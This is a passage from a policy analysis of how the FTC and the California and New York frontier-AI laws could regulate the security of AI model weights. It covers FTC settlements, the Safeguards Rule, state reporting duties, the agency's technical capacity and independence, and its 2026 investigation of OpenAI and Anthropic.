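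Vague standards become more specific as cases add up, as happened with negligence law. Solove and Hartzog compiled a long list of inadequate security practices from the FTC's complaints, from ignoring known vulnerabilities to throwing records into unsecured dumpsters. They also see settlements as having an advantage over court rulings, because the company has agreed to the terms and so at least one business considers them workable. They concede that the same terms may not suit other businesses.

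### What untested settlements leave out

Manne and Stout (2018), in *When "Reasonable" Isn't*, reply that common law needs reasoning, and the settlements contain almost none. They argue that judges and scholars trying to write a "Restatement" of data security law, a reference work summarizing the principles behind the cases, would soon get stuck. The FTC lists a company's failings without explaining which ones were decisive or, for example, how a company's size affects what it should spend on security.

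A 2014 study derived 72 reasonable practices from the 47 data security cases the FTC had brought by then (not the same 47 that DFRLab studied). An FTC commissioner had called the government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework "fully consistent" with the agency's approach. That framework draws on five industry standards, of which the most complete covers 66 of the 72 practices and the least complete covers 21. A company could therefore follow one of these standards fully and still omit a practice whose absence the FTC had faulted at another company. The omission wouldn't necessarily break the law, since the FTC has never required every company to adopt all 72 practices, but the company can't tell which ones it may safely skip.

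The FTC's lawyer helped critics of case-by-case enforcement during oral argument in the LabMD appeal. One judge asked whether the case showed the importance of making rules, and the lawyer answered that the agency regulated data security case by case, as the Supreme Court allows. Another judge remarked that it then didn't matter whether a company had any notice, and the lawyer replied, "Correct, correct." That answer overstated the law, because the Third Circuit had already held in the Wyndham case that companies are entitled to fair notice.

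Courts could supply the missing reasoning if more companies contested the FTC's cases, but Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, explains why few do. A private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before demanding documents, whereas the FTC can demand them before a judge has reviewed its accusation. A company that contests the case in the FTC's own tribunal can end up before the commissioners, and in 2013 one commissioner said they had sided with the agency's staff in every case for nearly twenty years. Sperry adds that even the more specific orders the FTC has written since 2019 offer no safe harbor, so a company that did everything an order lists could still face a claim of inadequate security after a breach.

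Both sides are partly right, because the settlements make clear which security practices are inadequate but give poor notice of which are sufficient. They gave Wyndham enough notice, since it had left card numbers unencrypted. But a frontier developer deciding whether to move its weights to an isolated network needs to know what level of security is sufficient.

Common law also needs a steady supply of disputes. The FTC brings only a few data security actions a year, and none of its known cases concerns model weights. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers and thefts may stay secret, a common law of weight security might never develop.

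### How the password advice changed

The FTC's reversal on forced password changes, which DFRLab traced, is the best evidence that case-by-case enforcement can adapt. In its 2010 complaint against Twitter, the agency objected that the company had not made administrators' passwords expire, for example every 90 days. In March 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then the FTC's chief technologist, advised organizations to reconsider the practice because people forced to change their passwords tend to make small, predictable changes. She cited a study of old university accounts in which researchers who knew a person's previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries for 17% of accounts.

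The FTC changed its position by no longer accusing companies of failing to force password changes. It could do this without holding hearings or amending a regulation. But the last such complaint came in 2011, five years before Cranor's blog post, and the post did not formally withdraw anything. A lawyer who treated the old complaints as precedent, as Solove and Hartzog say lawyers do, would have kept telling clients to force password changes.

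### The Safeguards Rule

For one part of the economy, the FTC does have a security rule. A 1999 financial privacy law told it to write one for financial companies that other regulators don't cover, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. The original Safeguards Rule read much like an old consent order and required a security program suited to the company's size and risks. The FTC revised it in 2021, and most of the new requirements took effect in June 2023. They include:

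- encryption of customer information in storage and in transit
- multifactor login for anyone who uses the company's information systems
- logs of what authorized users do
- a penetration test every year and vulnerability scans every six months, unless the company monitors its systems continuously
- a qualified person in charge, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year.

Since May 2024, a company must also tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers without authorization.

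The rule allows some flexibility. The person in charge of a company's security program can approve an equally secure alternative to multifactor login, and a company with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers can skip the penetration tests. Cost was still the main objection. The car dealers' trade association estimated that an average dealership would pay about $294,000 at first and $277,000 a year after that. The association had an interest in a high figure, and the FTC thought companies that had followed the old rule would already be doing much of the work. Commissioners Phillips and Wilson voted against the revision because they feared that companies would spend money on complying with a checklist instead of addressing their own greatest risks.

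No published study appears to have measured whether the revised rule reduced breaches. The rule's clearest benefit is that the FTC now hears directly about intrusions at these companies. Even under the rule, the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation, because Congress attached no civil penalty to it.

### Why the FTC has no general security rule

Most federal agencies make a rule by publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final version. To define unfair or deceptive practices for a whole industry, the FTC must follow a much slower procedure that Congress set in 1975. Lawyers quoted by Solove and Hartzog wrote in 2010 that this procedure involves an industry-wide investigation, draft staff reports and public hearings with cross-examination, and that the FTC had not attempted it in 32 years. The FTC must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent,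 which would be hard to show for a few AI developers that keep their security secret.

The FTC can complete this procedure, as it did between December 2021 and early 2024 to ban impersonation of businesses and government agencies, a practice few people defend. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on canceling subscriptions, issued under the same procedure, because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.

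In August 2022 the FTC took the first step toward a general rule on commercial surveillance and data security by publishing 95 questions for public comment, including whether the Safeguards Rule could serve as a model for other industries. It received more than 11,000 comments but had still not proposed a rule when its chair, Lina Khan, left in early 2025. Even after a proposal, a final rule would have been far off. Revising the Safeguards Rule took almost seven years from the first request for comments to full effect, even though the FTC used the ordinary procedure, which is faster than the one required for the general rule.

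### What California and New York require

Two states have set rules for frontier developers by statute. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

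The table is based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| | Section 5 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | No specific duty | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights | The same, described "in detail" |
| False statements | Illegal if material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or the framework | The same |
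| Report of a weight theft | No general duty | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Who enforces it | FTC | State attorney general | State attorney general, with rules from a new office in the financial services department |
| Maximum penalty | Usually none for a first violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

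Neither state sets a minimum level of security. A developer has to describe how it protects its weights, but it could comply by describing a weak system and following it. A developer that finds its framework too demanding can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording of these laws probably also explains why OpenAI describes its protections for "unreleased" weights.

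### A false statement without a misled consumer

The states' ban on false statements removes the hardest part of an FTC case about model weights, which is showing that the statement mattered to customers. Suppose a developer states in its framework that a second employee must approve every request to read the weights, but for three months the system approves requests automatically. California's attorney general could prove the statement false with the framework and the access logs, whether the framework was meant for customers, regulators or investors. The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to customers.

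The statement must still be "materially" false, a term the law does not define. A falsehood is presumably material if it matters to someone judging the developer's risks. For a false statement about access to model weights, that is much easier to show than an effect on a purchase.

The states have also made their own task harder by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Under Section 5, by contrast, Zoom's denial that it had meant to deceive anyone was no defense. In California, a developer that had carefully tested its approval system and missed the fault might escape the false-statement charge. It could still face a separate charge for failing to follow its own framework.

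SB 53 also makes hidden qualifications easier to investigate. A developer may redact its published documents to protect its security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. If a developer redacted a caveat like those Anthropic withheld in August from a document the law requires, the attorney general would know that the original still existed. The law also protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection might cover an engineer who knew that nobody was checking the approvals.

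The fines are modest for companies of this size. Neither law expressly counts each day as a separate violation, so a failure that lasted a year might cost $1 million, compared with about $19.4 million at the daily rate for breaking an FTC order. But the states can seek their penalty for a first violation.

### The theft that nobody has to report

If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and uses them quietly, probably neither state requires a report, because nobody has died or been injured. New York's bill as introduced, available on the State Senate website, counted the theft of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. A summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, written before the 2026 amendments, lists unauthorized disclosure of weights among the events to report within 72 hours.

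The amendments replaced that wording with California's narrower definition. They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the outside audits required in earlier drafts. For a regulator concerned with stolen weights, the reporting duty was probably the greatest loss, because a developer can know that its weights were stolen long before anyone can connect them to an injury.

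### Congress and preemption

Federal law could preempt, or override, these state rules. Days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, as the National Law Review noted. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute.

Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

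*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, so the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still apply wherever they were stricter.

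Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The White House has been quicker, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Because the developers do the hiring, those auditors may have some of the same reasons to be lenient that assessors have under FTC orders.

### Rules for a defense that keeps changing

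Case-by-case enforcement lets the FTC apply the latest expert opinion in each new complaint, which seems useful when the best defense changes within months, but in practice the complaints come late. The FTC announced its Marriott case ten years after the intruders first got in. The Safeguards Rule shows that detailed regulation isn't necessarily faster. Neither method could keep up with attacks on model weights if every technical change required a new case or rulemaking.

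A better approach is to separate duties that will go out of date from those that won't. Ten years from now, a developer should still keep a list of every copy of its weights, log who reads them, tell the truth about its protections and report a theft. Legislators can safely put these duties into a statute.

Technical limits need more care because model sizes change. If network transfers are limited to 1 gigabyte an hour, stealing a 2-terabyte model takes 83 days. If a later model of equal ability fits into 500 gigabytes, the developer has only 21 days to notice the theft. A rule could instead require that copying any frontier model over the network take at least 60 days. The permitted rate would then fall to about 0.35 gigabytes an hour for the smaller model, and an inspector could still measure it.

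No formula of this kind can determine when developers should adopt an entirely new defense. A specialist body with the power to revise its requirements every few months would decide this better than Congress or a series of FTC complaints. It would need engineers who understood the defenses, and it would have to let developers use equally good alternatives. Case-by-case enforcement would still be useful for reckless failures that the body had not anticipated.

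New York's new office is the closest these laws come to creating such a body. It can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could try to require developers to report every theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. A developer would object that the legislature had removed almost exactly that duty from the law, and the office would have to argue that its power to ask for more information was broad enough to restore it.

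## The FTC's technical capacity and political independence

Without a specialist body for AI security, the FTC would have to judge a frontier developer's defenses with its own staff and whatever experts it could hire or borrow. Those staff work for commissioners whom the president can now fire at will, and this could affect which developers the agency investigates.

### Budget and staff

The FTC covers most of the US economy with just over a thousand staff, about half of whom work on competition cases such as mergers.

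| Fiscal year | Funding | Full-time positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 approved |
| 2027 (requested) | $426.7 million | 1,183 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the FTC's funding history, and those for 2026 from National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). The 2027 request would roughly restore what Congress cut. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

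Under the budget request, privacy and identity protection would stay nearly flat at 71 people and $17.8 million, about 6% of the requested staff and 4% of the money. Data security is only part of these employees' work. In 2025 Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, listed laws on children's privacy, credit reporting and sales of Americans' data to foreign adversaries among the agency's privacy priorities.

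The attacker in the draft SL5 standard, by comparison, has the equivalent of 1,000 experts. But the FTC only has to judge whether a developer's statements about its defenses are true and well founded, not defeat such an attacker. For many statements, that is fairly easy. For example, a lawyer and one technologist could probably find out whether everyone with access to the weights uses a second login factor.

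It would be much harder to judge whether an isolated network would hold up against a foreign intelligence service. The FTC would need people who understand data-center hardware, cloud administration and the recruitment of insiders. At the privacy program's average cost of about $250,000 a year per position, assigning six specialists to one developer for six months would cost about $750,000, or 4% of that program's yearly budget. The FTC could afford this for one case, but it would have trouble hiring the specialists, because most federal salaries are capped just under $200,000 and AI developers can pay far more.

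### Technologists and outside experts

The FTC has had a chief technologist since about 2011, when the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten took the job. In 2015 it added a small research office to help its lawyers investigate new products. Lina Khan, then its chair, created a separate Office of Technology in February 2023 so that technologists could work on cases across the agency.

It is unclear how many people the FTC's Office of Technology employs now. In its April 2026 *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, the agency named four components that carry out its consumer protection and competition work, and the Office of Technology was not among them. The list also leaves out the general counsel's office, so the omission doesn't show that the technologists have left.

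The FTC can also hire outside experts for a case. It used Raquel Hill, a computer scientist at Indiana University, in its case against LabMD to explain what reasonable security would have looked like. Many academics could do that for a medical laboratory's network, but far fewer people know how to protect model weights. Many of those who do, though not RAND's researchers, work for AI developers, their cloud providers, or the government.

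The FTC's investigation includes METR, an independent nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and works closely with the developers, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR specializes in model behavior, so it could not have judged a data center's security on its own, but its staff would have been useful advisers.

### What the intelligence agencies know

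The FTC is not an intelligence agency and is not known to receive regular classified briefings about attacks on AI developers. Congress requires it to report on ransomware and other cyberattacks linked to countries such as China and Russia, but for these reports it draws on consumer complaints, which a theft of model weights is unlikely to produce.

Classified information would also be awkward to use in an FTC case. Congress has set out a procedure for handling such information in criminal trials, but it doesn't apply to civil ones. If the National Security Agency (NSA) learned that a foreign government was running a stolen American model, it might refuse to let the FTC mention this in a complaint, because that could reveal how the NSA found out. The information would still be valuable as a tip, because FTC staff could demand the developer's access logs for the relevant weeks and build the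 case on those.

Several agencies have expertise that the FTC lacks:

| Agency | What it could help judge | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Network defenses and the response to a break-in | Companies may share less with it if it helps to prosecute them |
| NSA | Whether defenses would slow a state attacker | Its best evidence is secret |
| FBI | Insider threats and how a theft happened | It may want to keep its own investigation quiet |
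| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Whether a developer meets a technical standard | It writes standards and doesn't investigate companies |
| Energy Department laboratories | Isolated networks and physical security | Their experience is mostly with government sites |

Section 8 of the FTC Act requires other departments to give the FTC their records on a company, and to lend it staff, when the president directs them to. The FTC can also ask informally, but an agency can refuse unless the president orders it to help. The White House would therefore have to at least tolerate a case that depended on the NSA's expertise.

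### How commissioners lost their protection

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. It has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners can belong to one party. Under the FTC Act, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the president could remove a commissioner only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", not over a policy disagreement.

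President Franklin Roosevelt tested that limit in 1933 by firing William Humphrey, a commissioner whose views he disliked. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or court more than that of the executive branch.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter sued, and a federal trial court ordered her reinstatement. The appeals court refused to suspend that order because the precedent *Humphrey's Executor* applied directly. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case.

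On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who can ensure this only by being free to fire them. The majority considered the FTC to be exercising executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in its own tribunal and sues companies in federal court, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

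Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also objected that the majority spared the Federal Reserve without explaining why monetary policy should be the exception. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known they would lose their independence. Congress could take some of those powers back, but Gorsuch noted that it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

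The ruling also creates uncertainty about the FTC's tribunal. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire officials whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may affect administrative law judges. If a president could fire these judges, a developer that contested an FTC complaint might face a judge and commissioners whose jobs all depended on the White House.

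### A commission with one party

The FTC has had only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. They can still act because the FTC's rules base a quorum on the number of commissioners in office, not the number of seats. In November 2026, Trump nominated Mufarrige to be the third. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Mufarrige's Senate hearing was due on December 1, as the administration hurried to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

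ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026) says the ruling lets a president fill such agencies with members of a single party. That is not quite right for the FTC, because its statute still limits each party to three seats. But a president can get much the same result by firing the other party's commissioners and leaving their seats empty.

An FTC without minority-party commissioners is less likely to explain the weaknesses in its own cases. Chopra and Slaughter showed what the Zoom settlement failed to give customers. The FTC's evidence in the LifeLock case was under seal, and most of what the public knows about the arguments against the agency's position comes from Ohlhausen's dissent. If the FTC settled with an AI developer on weak terms, or charged one on thin evidence, outsiders might have no dissent to read, and the underlying documents would probably be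 secret for security reasons.

### The Rytr reversal and the Media Matters demand

Two episodes from 2025 show how political priorities can affect the FTC's work, though the evidence differs in strength.

The FTC's withdrawal of its order against Rytr, the AI writing company, in December 2025 is the weaker evidence. It followed the White House's instruction to review orders that burden AI innovation, and by then the Democrats who had supported the settlement were gone. But Ferguson had opposed the case from the start. In a September 2024 dissent, which Mufarrige quotes, he objected to treating an AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". A commissioner with that view would have wanted to withdraw the order without the president's instruction. The vote still shows that a change of commissioners can end an order meant to last many years, and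 an order about model weights would face the same risk.

The case of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, is more troubling. In November 2023 the group reported that X had shown large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Several advertisers left X, and X sued the group. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand about possible advertising boycotts. The materials the FTC requested included documents from the group's litigation with X.

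Media Matters sued the FTC over its demand, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it, finding that it was probably retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. She relied partly on hostile public comments about Media Matters from people Ferguson had brought to the agency. That October an appeals court refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed.

The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers and other groups had illegally agreed to boycott certain websites. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing not to deal with someone, and the agency had sent demands to other organizations too. It also argued that Media Matters had sued too early, because a company that ignores a demand faces no penalty until a court orders it to comply. These arguments have some merit, and Sooknanan's ruling was preliminary. But a demand can harm its recipient before any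 court enforces it, since the recipient has to hire lawyers and its partners may grow wary.

The FTC describes its role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the April testimony, it told senators that it doesn't "get to pick and choose what laws we like", and a few lines later that it had often been "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities. Every administration sets priorities, and an agency with so few staff has to, but the concern is that it will choose targets because of their politics.

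Concerns about the FTC's political independence are older than the *Slaughter* ruling. House Republicans accused the FTC under Lina Khan of harassing X when the law still protected her from removal. That protection limited what a president could make commissioners do, but it didn't stop them from having political aims of their own.

### The investigation of AI developers

The FTC has investigated AI developers under both parties. In July 2023, when Khan was chair, news outlets reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. According to the law firm FKKS, the FTC requested all advertisements and public statements about what OpenAI's products could do, research on how consumers understood them, and details of how OpenAI marketed them to businesses. The FTC also asked about a bug that had shown users the titles of other people's chats and some payment information, and about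 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. No public charges are known to have followed.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed the current investigation, which it had opened that summer. The day before, leading technology companies had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes the accord as one page long, with no penalties or timeline, and notes that Ferguson was in the room when OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

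On October 4 Trump named Ferguson one of four leaders of his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Another is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no budget or statutory authority and answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents about their privacy policies, according to Curi. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic was pitching its stock offering to investors that day. It had already warned them in its filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and said the investigation could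 lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The FTC had announced no charges by early December.

### Ordinary enforcement or selective pressure

There is a good case that this is ordinary enforcement. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents, and the FTC would have looked negligent if it had ignored them. The agency opened the investigation before the task force existed. Its requests for marketing materials and incident records resemble those a Democratic chair sent to OpenAI three years earlier. The FTC also says that people at other AI companies have received demands to testify, and it plans to send more document demands. The recipients can contest the demands in the usual way.

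The argument that the FTC is pressuring companies selectively rests on who leads it and how it has publicized its actions. FTC investigations are generally non-public, yet on the day of Anthropic's investor pitch, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic and did not name the other companies. The FTC has confirmed investigations before, including the one into Facebook in 2018, but naming only one of several companies is harder to explain. Ferguson is also investigating two companies that he is supposed to work with on the task force. A developer negotiating with the task force over incident reports might reasonably fear that refusing would affect how the FTC treats it, even if Ferguson never suggested this.

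The evidence does not fully support Curi's claim that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors. OpenAI received a similar document demand, and nobody outside the FTC knows how the demands for testimony compare. The decision to investigate looks ordinary, and the best reason to suspect political selection is the publicity around Anthropic. The argument for political selection would be much stronger if the FTC charged Anthropic but took no action against a competitor with similar incidents and claims.

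Ferguson's two jobs could also help the investigation, because the task force lets him directly ask Clayton, the head of the intelligence agencies, for the expertise on state attackers that the FTC lacks. But under the FTC Act, the agency can share documents it obtains through civil investigative demands mainly with Congress and law enforcement agencies. A White House task force doesn't obviously qualify, so Ferguson would have to keep what he learns as an investigator separate from what he tells the task force's other leaders.

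### Whether the investigation covers model weights

The investigation is not known to cover the security of model weights. Published descriptions of the October demands don't mention weights, and the FTC has not released the demands. A request for records on "security incidents" could include theft or attempted theft of weights, depending on how the FTC defined the term. Records about safeguards might describe who can read the weights, or only the limits on what AI agents can do.

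The combination of requests would still suit a deception case about model weights. Staff could compare a developer's security claims to customers with its internal records of what had gone wrong. Ferguson, however, has argued for keeping consumer protection narrow. He warned in the subtitle of a 2024 speech, "Staying in Our Lane," against using consumer protection law to solve other problems. He might well regard espionage against an AI developer as one of those problems, although he has since taken a broad interest in AI safety.

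If the FTC collected detailed records of how developers protect their weights, those records would pose the same risk as an assessor's working papers, and a foreign intelligence service might find the FTC's network easier to enter than the developers'. Here too, staff could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices instead of collecting them.
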